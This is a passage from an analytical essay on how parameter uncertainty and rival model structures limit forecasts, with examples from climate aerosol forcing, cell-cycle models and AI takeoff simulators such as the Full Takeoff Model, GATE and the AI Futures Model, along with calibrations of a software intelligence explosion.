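| The same, once the ocean has stopped absorbing heat | 2.8 °C | 5.6 °C |

While aerosols and greenhouse gases grow in step, the forecast depends on the same combination of sensitivity and total forcing as the record, so the settings produce similar forecasts. Once aerosols fall, differences in aerosol forcing no longer offset differences in sensitivity, and the forecast depends on sensitivity itself. Knutti states the same condition for real projections, which depend little on the strength of aerosol forcing over the next few decades if the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stays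 similar.

There were good reasons to expect that ratio to change. *Strong present-day aerosol cooling implies a hot future* (Andreae et al., 2005) points out that aerosols stay in the atmosphere for a much shorter time than greenhouse gases and that governments want cleaner air. It argues that if aerosols had been offsetting a lot of warming, future warming could reach or exceed the top of the range projected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

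Knutti repeated Kiehl's comparison using the newer models behind the IPCC's 2007 report and found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing. The models showed similar warming for different reasons, and he thought this was unlikely to be chance. Modellers know the temperature record when they decide which aerosol data to use and which uncertain processes to include.

To test how the correlation affected forecasts, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol strengths. He compared sets of runs in which the two were correlated with a set in which they were not. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 more than halved the spread for the twentieth century and the early twenty-first, but made little difference by 2100, when aerosol forcing was small compared with greenhouse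 forcing.

Knutti then made aerosol cooling stronger by 0.5 W/m², and the simulated past no longer matched the observations. To restore the match by changing only climate sensitivity, he had to raise its average by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C. The adjusted runs reproduced the twentieth century but warmed much more in the long term. He thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was smaller than most aerosol models suggested.

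S. E. Schwartz and colleagues had argued in 2007 that the narrow range of simulated temperatures gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that the correlation is neither surprising nor a problem if users treat the models as a set that the observations have already filtered. On that reading, past warming constrains the parameters, much like the test that defines an acceptable set, so it can't also confirm the models independently. This seems right, but it helps only if the set covers the plausible range, and Knutti says that these models probably did not. The dispute has little bearing on the conclusion that humans caused the warming. Knutti explains that this conclusion rests on patterns of change across space and time, which natural causes fail to reproduce even when their effects are scaled up.

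### Prediction without understanding

The ERK forecast succeeded, but biologists did not learn the individual reaction rates from it. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, argue that this is a general trade-off. The forecast is reliable because the output hardly changes when most parameters do. For the same reason, reproducing the output is poor evidence about those parameters, or about whether the mechanism they describe operates in the cell.

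Their example is the cycle of cell division in frog embryos, which takes about 40 minutes. A detailed model has 13 free parameters. A minimal model has three, and replaces much of the chemistry with a single measured curve that describes how the cell switches between dividing and not dividing. Both models oscillate in much the same way. Gelens and colleagues scanned the rates at which the cell makes and destroys cyclin B, a protein that drives division, to find which pairs of rates could give a period within a minute of the correct one. These pairs filled about 85% of the scanned space in the detailed model, where the other 11 parameters were free to compensate, but only about 2% in the minimal model.

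The minimal model had an extra measurement, the switching curve, so the comparison is uneven. Gelens and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the detailed model couldn't make good use of the curve anyway. In that model the curve depends on all 11 internal parameters, and fitting them to it would only select another large region of equally good settings. That is plausible, but the 85% and 2% figures don't test it, because the two models weren't fitted to the same data.

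The older work is less opposed to this argument than it may seem. Gutenkunst and colleagues value tight forecasts chiefly as a way to test a model's structure. If an experimental result falls outside the range of forecasts from all acceptable parameter settings, adjusting the parameters cannot explain it, and some assumption in the model is probably wrong. A successful forecast is weaker evidence about structure because, as Transtrum and colleagues accept, a model with the wrong microscopic details may still forecast well. Success therefore does not show that a sloppy model has the right mechanism, which matters for forecasting whenever someone plans to change that mechanism.

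Gelens and colleagues note that a modeller can still interpret a sloppy model by finding the few stiff parameter combinations that govern it, as in the reduction of the growth-factor model to 12 parameters.

### Where robustness fails

A new regime can make a forecast depend on parameter combinations that past data did not constrain, as when aerosols decline, the rain stops or AI takes over research. But this doesn't always happen. Blocking PI3K changed the cell's network, yet the forecast still depended on combinations that the fit had determined. A modeller can tell which case applies by running all the acceptable parameter settings under the new conditions and seeing whether the forecasts still agree, provided that the simulator represents the change.

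Long extrapolation has a similar effect even when the regime stays the same. Transtrum and colleagues describe a sloppy model as interpolating between observed points, and expect it to forecast well with loose parameters when the forecast lies among those points. In the power series from the previous section, the terms after the first ten were negligible within the measured range, which ended at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9 the same terms can add up to about 3.5. More distant forecasts are not always less certain, though. After the tenfold jump in research, the three settings of the growth law agreed about the distant future despite disagreeing about the next five years.

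The variance formula fails when the forecast has a threshold, because it assumes the forecast changes in proportion to changes in the parameters. Suppose the forecast is the share of cells that divide, z = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the best fit is x = −10 with a standard deviation of 10. At the best fit, z and its slope are both nearly zero, so the formula gives z a standard deviation of 0.0005. But x is above zero in 16% of the acceptable settings, and in those more than half of the cells divide. If the best fit is x = 0 instead, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.5 for a share that can't exceed 1.

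Sampling the acceptable settings avoids both errors. Gutenkunst and colleagues give an example from the growth-factor model's forecast of Mek activity. If an experiment had found three-quarters activity at eight minutes, that result would have counted against the model according to the sampled range, but not according to the formula. They explain that the quadratic approximation is, by definition, nearly flat in sloppy directions, so how far the parameters can really move depends on higher-order effects, which the formula omits.

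A wrong structure is harder to detect, because every acceptable parameter setting shares the fault. Only seven of the 23 climate models in Knutti's comparison included the first indirect effect of aerosols, through their influence on clouds, so the spread among the other 16 could not reflect uncertainty about it. The energy-balance equation also has a structural fault, because it treats climate sensitivity as constant. Some regions where warming most reduces the planet's heat loss, such as the eastern tropical Pacific, have so far warmed slowly. Climate scientists expect them to catch up, so sensitivity estimates from the historical record tend to be too low.

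The tank model shows how large such an error can be. Suppose the real catchment has two stores of water. When the rain stops, one supplies 98% of the stream and drains at a rate of 0.5 per day. The other supplies 2% and drains at 0.01 per day. A modeller who assumes a single tank, and has records only of dry spells of up to two days, will find that k = 0.485 fits to within 0.2% of the starting flow. If the data determine k to within 1%, the model forecasts a flow on the twentieth day of a drought between 0.0056% and 0.0068% of the starting flow. The true figure is about 1.6%, more than 250 times as high, because by then nearly all the water comes from the slow store. The forecast range was narrow because the modeller varied only k and kept the number of tanks fixed.

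## What the record settles in AI takeoff simulators

Takeoff simulators can have dozens of parameters, and historical data bear on only some of them. Modellers borrow other values from neuroscience, economics or engineering, and guess the rest.

Three simulators published between 2023 and 2025 show how much a forecast can depend on borrowed and guessed values. Two 2026 calibrations of smaller models, whose inputs are easier to trace, address whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

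### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's equations. Three production functions describe the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research, each combining capital, human labour and computing. Larger training runs automate more tasks, which raises output. The extra output pays for more chips and research, which make still larger runs possible. The model measures training runs in effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) multiplied by software efficiency.

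Davidson estimated some parameters from data. For the returns to hardware research, he divided the growth in computing per dollar between 2006 and 2022 by the growth in cumulative research spending. The result was 5.2, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He borrowed other values. The effective compute needed for AGI, 10³⁶ FLOP, comes from comparisons with the human brain. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.67, draws on estimates for capital and labour in whole economies, as Tadepalli notes.

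Two important values were closer to guesses. Davidson assumed that automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, and that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate 6% of tasks.

With Davidson's preferred settings, AGI arrives by about 2040 after a takeoff of about three and a half years. A Monte Carlo analysis, which draws the parameters at random from their ranges, gave a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, counting only runs that reached AGI before 2100. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer figures, the same basic approach gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

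Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists the analyses published with the model. They include a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, a second with more aggressive assumptions about the compute needed for automation, and a test of which parameters matter most. Epoch AI calls that last test superficial. Such a test also covers only the numbers that a user can change, so it misses the assumptions that are in the model's code.

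### A formula between two guesses

One such assumption concerns how much effective compute it takes to automate the easier tasks. The user chooses the threshold for automating all tasks, 10^T FLOP, and the factor, 10^G, by which it exceeds the threshold for automating 20% of them. The code calculates the other thresholds from T and G. For example, it puts 50% automation at 10^(T − 4G/7) FLOP and 5% at 10^(T − 9.5G/7) FLOP.

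If a user assumes the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought but keeps the 20% threshold the same, T and G both rise by 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's settings (T = 36, G = 4) | Harder final tasks (T = 39, G = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The formula stretches the whole curve around the 20% point, so a user who changes only their opinion about the hardest tasks makes the first 5% of tasks about 12 times easier. Investors therefore wake up about two and a half years earlier.

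A simple alternative is to make the lower thresholds fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, 0.139 for 10% automation and 0.037 for 5%. This rule gives practically the same thresholds as the original code at Davidson's settings, but the forecasts diverge at other settings. If 20% automation still takes 10³² FLOP but some technique then makes full automation possible with almost no further compute, the original code brings AGI forward by a little over a year and the alternative by 3.4 years.

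This is equifinality of structure, because the two rules agree at the default settings and the record contains no case of AI passing 20% automation that could be used to choose between them.

Davidson also concluded that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The simulator gives this result when the gap is widened and everything else stays fixed. In reality, whatever slows takeoff might affect other parameters too. If many tasks are awkward to automate, AI may also be a poorer substitute for human researchers, and AGI could then arrive later.

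### GATE

Epoch AI released its own simulator, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in 2025. GATE follows a similar loop from investment to computing, automation and output, but it also calculates how much a society that maximises its long-run welfare would invest. Epoch AI's documentation gives default values for 35 parameters and explains where they come from.

The equation for software progress is the research growth law with an extra factor:

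g = θ S^(−φ) I^λ × (log Sₘₐₓ − log S)/(log Sₘₐₓ − log S₀).

S is software efficiency, S₀ is its starting value, and I is spending on software research. The exponent φ plays the role of β. The extra factor slows progress to zero as efficiency approaches a maximum, Sₘₐₓ.

Epoch AI fits only θ directly, choosing it so that the equation reproduces present growth. It sets the returns λ/φ at 1.25, based on estimates between 0.5 and 3 for various kinds of software. For λ, it multiplies an estimate of about 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish by 0.35 to allow for price effects, and it uses the result, 0.14, for hardware research too. A tenfold rise in spending would at first multiply the growth rate by only 1.4 with this value, but by ten with Epoch AI's upper value of λ = 1. As the three settings of the growth law showed, steady past growth can't determine which value of λ is right.

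Even estimating the current growth in software efficiency involves a judgement. Estimates for language models and image recognition imply that software efficiency doubles every 8 to 16 months. Epoch AI chose 16 months, or growth of about 70% a year, because it thinks progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks.

The maximum is the most speculative of these values. Epoch AI sets it at 10,000 times present efficiency but considers anything from 100 to 10¹² plausible. By the time software efficiency has tripled, a maximum of 10,000 will have slowed growth by 12% and a maximum of 10¹² by 4%. This difference is far smaller than the disagreement about the growth rate itself, so the early record barely constrains the maximum. After a thousandfold gain, however, the maximum multiplies the growth rate by 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second,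 a threefold difference.

Other defaults come from less closely related sources. The computing power needed to run AI on the easiest task comes from a 1990s network that read handwritten characters, and the figure for the hardest task comes from estimates of the brain's computing power. The rate at which chips wear out comes from the Titan supercomputer, where graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average. Epoch AI used the construction times of 635 factories to set how fast the chip supply can expand.

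These measurements are respectable, but Epoch AI lists other parameters as the most influential: the returns to hardware and software research, the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, and the stage on the way there at which automation begins. The compute requirement comes from the same brain comparisons that Davidson used and ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, covering those eight orders of magnitude takes about seven years. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the stage at which automation begins.

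GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034. Epoch AI presents such dates as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the model more useful for qualitative patterns. It also says that simulated investment near the start can differ considerably from today's, because the model calculates the best investment path instead of following the actual one. So nobody has filtered the parameter combinations by how well the whole simulator reproduces recent history. In the growth-factor model of the cell, a forecast from separately measured parameters became nearly useless when a single important parameter was poorly constrained, and GATE has several important parameters that are poorly constrained.

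The calculation itself can also go wrong. In a shorter guide to GATE, Epoch AI suggests that when a result looks odd, users change the parameters slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. A large change may come from a numerical error, or the forecast may really be that sensitive to the parameters.

Some disagreements lie outside a simulator's parameters. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer of a GATE draft objects that the draft's assumptions in effect ignore AI that works faster or better than people. The simulator's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the reviewer's own median expectation. The reviewer suspected that changing the parameters could not close this gap, but was unsure after about three hours with the paper.

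### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model starts from the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures on software tasks, rather than from a brain-based estimate of the compute that full automation needs. It extrapolates the growth in these horizons to a guess at the horizon at which AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

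The extrapolation allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. After coding, the model tracks research taste, which is skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results. Automated coding helps less and less as computing power for experiments runs short, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment.

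Taste alone can sustain acceleration if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the previous one. The next doubling then takes 80% as long if better taste has meanwhile made experiments 2.5 times as valuable, but a third longer if it has made them only 1.5 times as valuable. In the model's fastest takeoffs, better taste is usually enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. In other runs, the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

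Data on taste are only starting to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which the company's 2025 models beat human researchers 50% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat them 64% of the time. Two such figures are weak evidence of how taste would improve once AI is far better than people.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its previous model, from April 2025, put the full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one puts it in about 2032. Most of the delay came from a change in how the model treats how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The group says that remodelling changed its views more than new evidence did, which means that much the same record was compatible with both dates.

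The takeoff forecasts also span a wide range. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Are takeoff simulators sloppy?

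The table sorts some of the main parameters by origin. The boundaries are rough, since choosing which borrowed figure to use is partly a guess.

| Simulator | Fitted to data | Borrowed | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Returns to hardware research | Compute needed for AGI; substitution between tasks | Gap between 20% and full automation; when investors wake up |
| GATE | Present growth of hardware efficiency; chip lifetimes | Compute needed for AGI; substitution between tasks; λ | Maximum software efficiency; when automation begins |
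| AI Futures Model | Growth of time horizons | Range of skill among human researchers, as a scale for taste | Horizon needed to automate coding |

The published descriptions of these simulators contain no Fisher-matrix analysis, so applying the results on sloppy models to them is an inference. GATE has many parameters, smooth outputs and parameters with overlapping effects, which usually make a model sloppy. For example, lowering either the software maximum or θ reduces growth.

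Some parameters of takeoff simulators are worse than sloppy because they set a threshold and are non-identifiable until events reach it. In the Full Takeoff Model, investors wake up when AI reaches 6%. Until then, a threshold of 8% or 15% would produce exactly the same history, so more precise data about the past can't help identify the right value.

### Two returns and one uncertain rate

Tadepalli models AI research with two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing on tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. A software intelligence explosion needs sufficient returns to both. Tasks that only humans can do hold research back unless capability rises enough, but as it rises, a fixed supply of computing has to cover more and more tasks, so efficiency has to rise too.

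The two returns are

r_E = e/n and r_C = ksh/((1 − σ)n),

and both must exceed 1. The table gives the six inputs. All growth rates are continuous, per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Average of four published estimates |
| n, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Headcounts at AI companies |
| h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
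| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Estimates of algorithmic progress and training compute |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Completion times of METR's tasks |
| σ, substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | GATE |

The capability formula rests on Tadepalli's simplifying assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before.

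Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from their ranges.

| | Efficiency returns, r_E | Capability returns, r_C |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the draws | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of draws above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. A point calibration would have hidden this variation and returned an explosion, because both baseline values are above 1.

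The estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns depends on weak inputs. The estimate of k comes from the only 15 METR tasks with measured human times over four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead, so that AI can't make up for missing human work at all, also lowers the returns to about 1.4. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5.

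Tadepalli says that no estimate exists for substitution between AI research tasks, and takes σ = 0.61 from GATE. Epoch AI had taken that value from the middle of a range of estimates for entire economies. Tadepalli therefore uses a figure about national production to represent how well AI and human researchers replace each other inside a laboratory.

### Which results survive

To find out which input matters most, Tadepalli calculated how much of the variance in the outcome (explosion or no explosion) would disappear on average if researchers knew one input exactly. Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance, research staff growth 11%, and each of the others 2% or less. Knowing all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

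The four estimates behind that rate are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The highest comes from the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance, which is closest to the quantity used in the model. Tadepalli gives it half the weight and the others a sixth each. Equal weights would lower the average from 0.92 to 0.79 and the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92. The point estimate would then no longer imply an explosion, and the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 would fall from 56% to about 42%.

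The assumed spread also leaves out much of the disagreement between sources, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty reported within each source and does not add the differences between them. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is about six standard deviations below the centre of the resulting distribution on a logarithmic scale, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low, even though the estimate helped to set the centre. Choosing a source at random for each draw, according to its weight, would include it. But this would hardly change how often the efficiency returns exceed 1, because the other three estimates are higher than the average.

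The choice of denominator is also a judgement call. Counting the computing used for experiments as a research input raises n to 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8. At the other extreme, Tadepalli mentions that the sector's research and engineering staff grows by about 23% a year, which would give returns of 4.4.

Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because they come from unrelated sources. But s depends on how fast algorithms improve, which also affects e. One draw can therefore combine slow algorithmic progress in the efficiency returns with very fast progress in the capability returns. The effect is probably small, since s alone explains only 1% of the variance. Drawing the inputs independently repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of combining separate estimates of λ and β without checking them against a common history.

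A more robust result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The reason is visible in the formulas. Dividing one return by the other gives

r_C/r_E = ksh/((1 − σ)e),

so the growth of research staff cancels. The answer to which return is lower does not depend on how anyone counts researchers. At the baseline the ratio is 3.2, and it takes a large change in the other inputs to push it below 1. With k = 0.52 and σ = 0 it falls to 0.5, so the result isn't certain even within the model.

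This makes efficiency the better target for a government that wants to prevent an explosion, as Tadepalli suggests. The size of the reduction needed is far less certain. Efficiency returns would have to fall by about 6% at the baseline, but by 60% at the top of the 95% interval.

These conclusions also depend on what the model includes. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could block an explosion even if both returns were high. It also includes superhuman research taste only as an efficiency gain, whereas taste is the main driver of the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

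### A 15% threshold and a 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already become useful enough to keep its own progress accelerating. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, and u is the proportional rise in research effort that AI provides for each extra point on the index. The figure 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72, or one unit in its natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the relation between scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does. With r = 1, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

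They say they have "almost no evidence" for u and offer only a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a 12-fold gain.

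Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the fourfold figure comes from an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

The return could have crossed the threshold recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

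The threshold is uncertain too, because r = 1 depends on the assumption that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, and they cite several other estimates of algorithmic progress. The table changes only the growth of efficiency and keeps research inputs tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research, r | Threshold for u |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
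| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Spending gives another way to estimate u. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, u equals the share spent on AI labour multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. For u to reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would have to take up about half of research spending with the higher factor, and slightly more than all of it with the lower one. They have no data on the actual share but think it is still low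 compared with the shares for human researchers and experiments. This supports their conclusion that the threshold lies ahead, though this estimate relies on the same uncertain r.

Their appendix describes a structural problem that none of these numbers would reveal. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute. Modellers usually assume that capability equals A × T. But advanced algorithms may only help in large training runs. In an extreme version of this, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. As long as A has stayed below T, the two equations give the same history. If A is 10 and T is 100, capability is 1,000 under both. If compute then stops growing and AI researchers raise A to 10,000, capability reaches a million under the usual equation but only 10,000 under the other.

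Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past algorithmic gains were larger at large scale, so the usual equation is wrong to some degree. But they point out that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different ones.

The two calibrations conflict less than they appear to. Tadepalli asks whether progress at historical rates would eventually produce an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to sustain an acceleration. Both estimate the returns to research at close to 1, and a modest change in the growth rates used in that estimate can reverse either answer.

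### The case for explicit guesses

The AI Futures Project defends its guesses by arguing that forecasters without a model make them too, but leave them unstated. A written model lets other people find an assumption they reject and see what changes when they replace it. The group also believes that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

The simulators' history supports part of this defence. A reader could discover the odd behaviour of the Full Takeoff Model's automation thresholds only because the code was public. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier model had exaggerated the speed-up before full automation, an error that would have been hard to notice in a purely verbal forecast.

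But making a guess explicit doesn't make it more accurate, and a simulator can make it look like a measurement. A user who sees an explosion in 49% of draws may not learn that the figure depends on giving one of four estimates half the weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, considers the group's model the best available for an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when coding will be fully automated.

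## Rival equations that fit the same AI data

Forecasters can agree on the data and still use different equations. No data were available to test the Full Takeoff Model's two rules for automation thresholds, but researchers have also fitted rival equations to real data on AI. When they model how AI companies combine staff and computing, the choice of equation determines whether a software intelligence explosion looks possible. When they model how long a task AI models can complete, the choice changes the forecast date of automated coding by years.

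### Can researchers replace computing?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think, and it needs computing to run their experiments. In a software intelligence explosion only the supply of thinking grows, so Whitfill and Wu ask how well it can replace computing. They write research input as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the computing used for research, L is labour, γ is the weight on computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution. F takes the place of R in the research growth law.

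Suppose that both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and that automated researchers then multiply labour by 100 while computing stays the same.

| σ | Research input after the rise | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.893 | 7.3 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, research input keeps growing with labour, and an explosion occurs if r exceeds 1, as in the simple law. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing limits research input. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning each advance makes the next easier to find. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

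The ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but it may be high. At σ = 0.893, research input can still rise 325-fold before it reaches the limit set by computing, which allows a large temporary speed-up.

### Two estimates of σ

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more computing per worker when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. With H for the number of staff, w for the wage and p for the price of computing, minimising the cost gives

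ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ)).

The slope of this line is σ. If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using four times as much computing per worker, σ is 2.

The second equation counts experiments instead of raw computing. As AI models grow, a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so the same computing pays for fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as E = xK/T, where T is the computing used for training and x is the gain from learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the formula for F gives

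ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + σ ln(γ/(1−γ)) − (1−σ) ln x.

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first equation gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with an R² of 0.857, meaning that it accounts for 85.7% of the variation in computing per worker. The second gives σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18) with an R² of 0.982. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate therefore allows a software intelligence explosion, while the second nearly rules one out.

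The estimates differ because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing halves while the largest training runs grow tenfold, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing over the period. In the first equation, they bought much more of an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that computing replaces labour easily. In the second, they spent more on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that labour could not easily replace it.

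### A constant in place of data

The second equation's higher R² is a poor reason to prefer it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set K to T/3 for every company and year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. The second equation is supposed to show how companies trade frontier experiments against labour, but this assumption fixes the number of experiments at x/3 in every observation.

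Setting K to T/3 also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, because the left side becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3 and the right side already contains ln T. Training compute grew so much over the period that this overlap alone produces a close fit. Only the number of staff is left to explain. An estimate of σ near zero therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ noticeably fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of computing.

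Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They also argue in its favour that if raw computing were the right input, adding training compute to the first equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it does. This argument is less persuasive because they didn't measure research computing. If the true research share drifted as training runs grew, the error in K would be related to T, and the estimate could change even if the first equation were correct.

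The first estimate is also uncertain. With data from 2020 onwards it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the threshold of 1 is less than one standard error away. Another way of calculating the price of computing lowers the estimate to 0.893, which is below the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Even if the second equation is right about the past, it rules out an explosion only while x stays roughly constant. AI systems doing research could raise x if they learned more from small runs, and this would increase the number of useful experiments without any new hardware. We can't tell from the record of human researchers how far AI could raise x.

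### Curves for the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons are a single series, so the choice of equation is a choice of curve. Let H₀ be the horizon at the start and D the time it takes to double. Exponential growth keeps D constant:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

In superexponential growth, the doublings get faster. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* used a version in which each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. The first takes D, the second D(1−α), the third D(1−α)², and n doublings take D[1 − (1−α)ⁿ]/α in total. Solving for n gives

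H = H₀ (1 − αt/D)^(ln 2/ln(1−α)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon reaches infinity when t = D/α. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months for D and 10% for α, that happens after 45 months.

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, levels off at a maximum:

H = Hₘₐₓ/(1 + e^(−k(t−τ))).

The horizon reaches half of Hₘₐₓ at the curve's inflection point, τ, where growth begins to slow. Long before τ, the curve is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k.

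Each curve in the table starts at 15 minutes, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at an 80% success rate in February 2025. Seven months is METR's long-run doubling time. The sigmoid starts with a doubling time of about 4.5 months and has a maximum of ten hours. That maximum is arbitrary and comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, where the blogger titotal used it for illustration.

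| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes | 2.7 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 95 minutes | 10 hours | 64 hours |
| Superexponential, α = 10% | 115 minutes | 38 hours | 9,900 hours |
| Sigmoid, maximum of 10 hours | 84 minutes | 5.1 hours | 8.7 hours |

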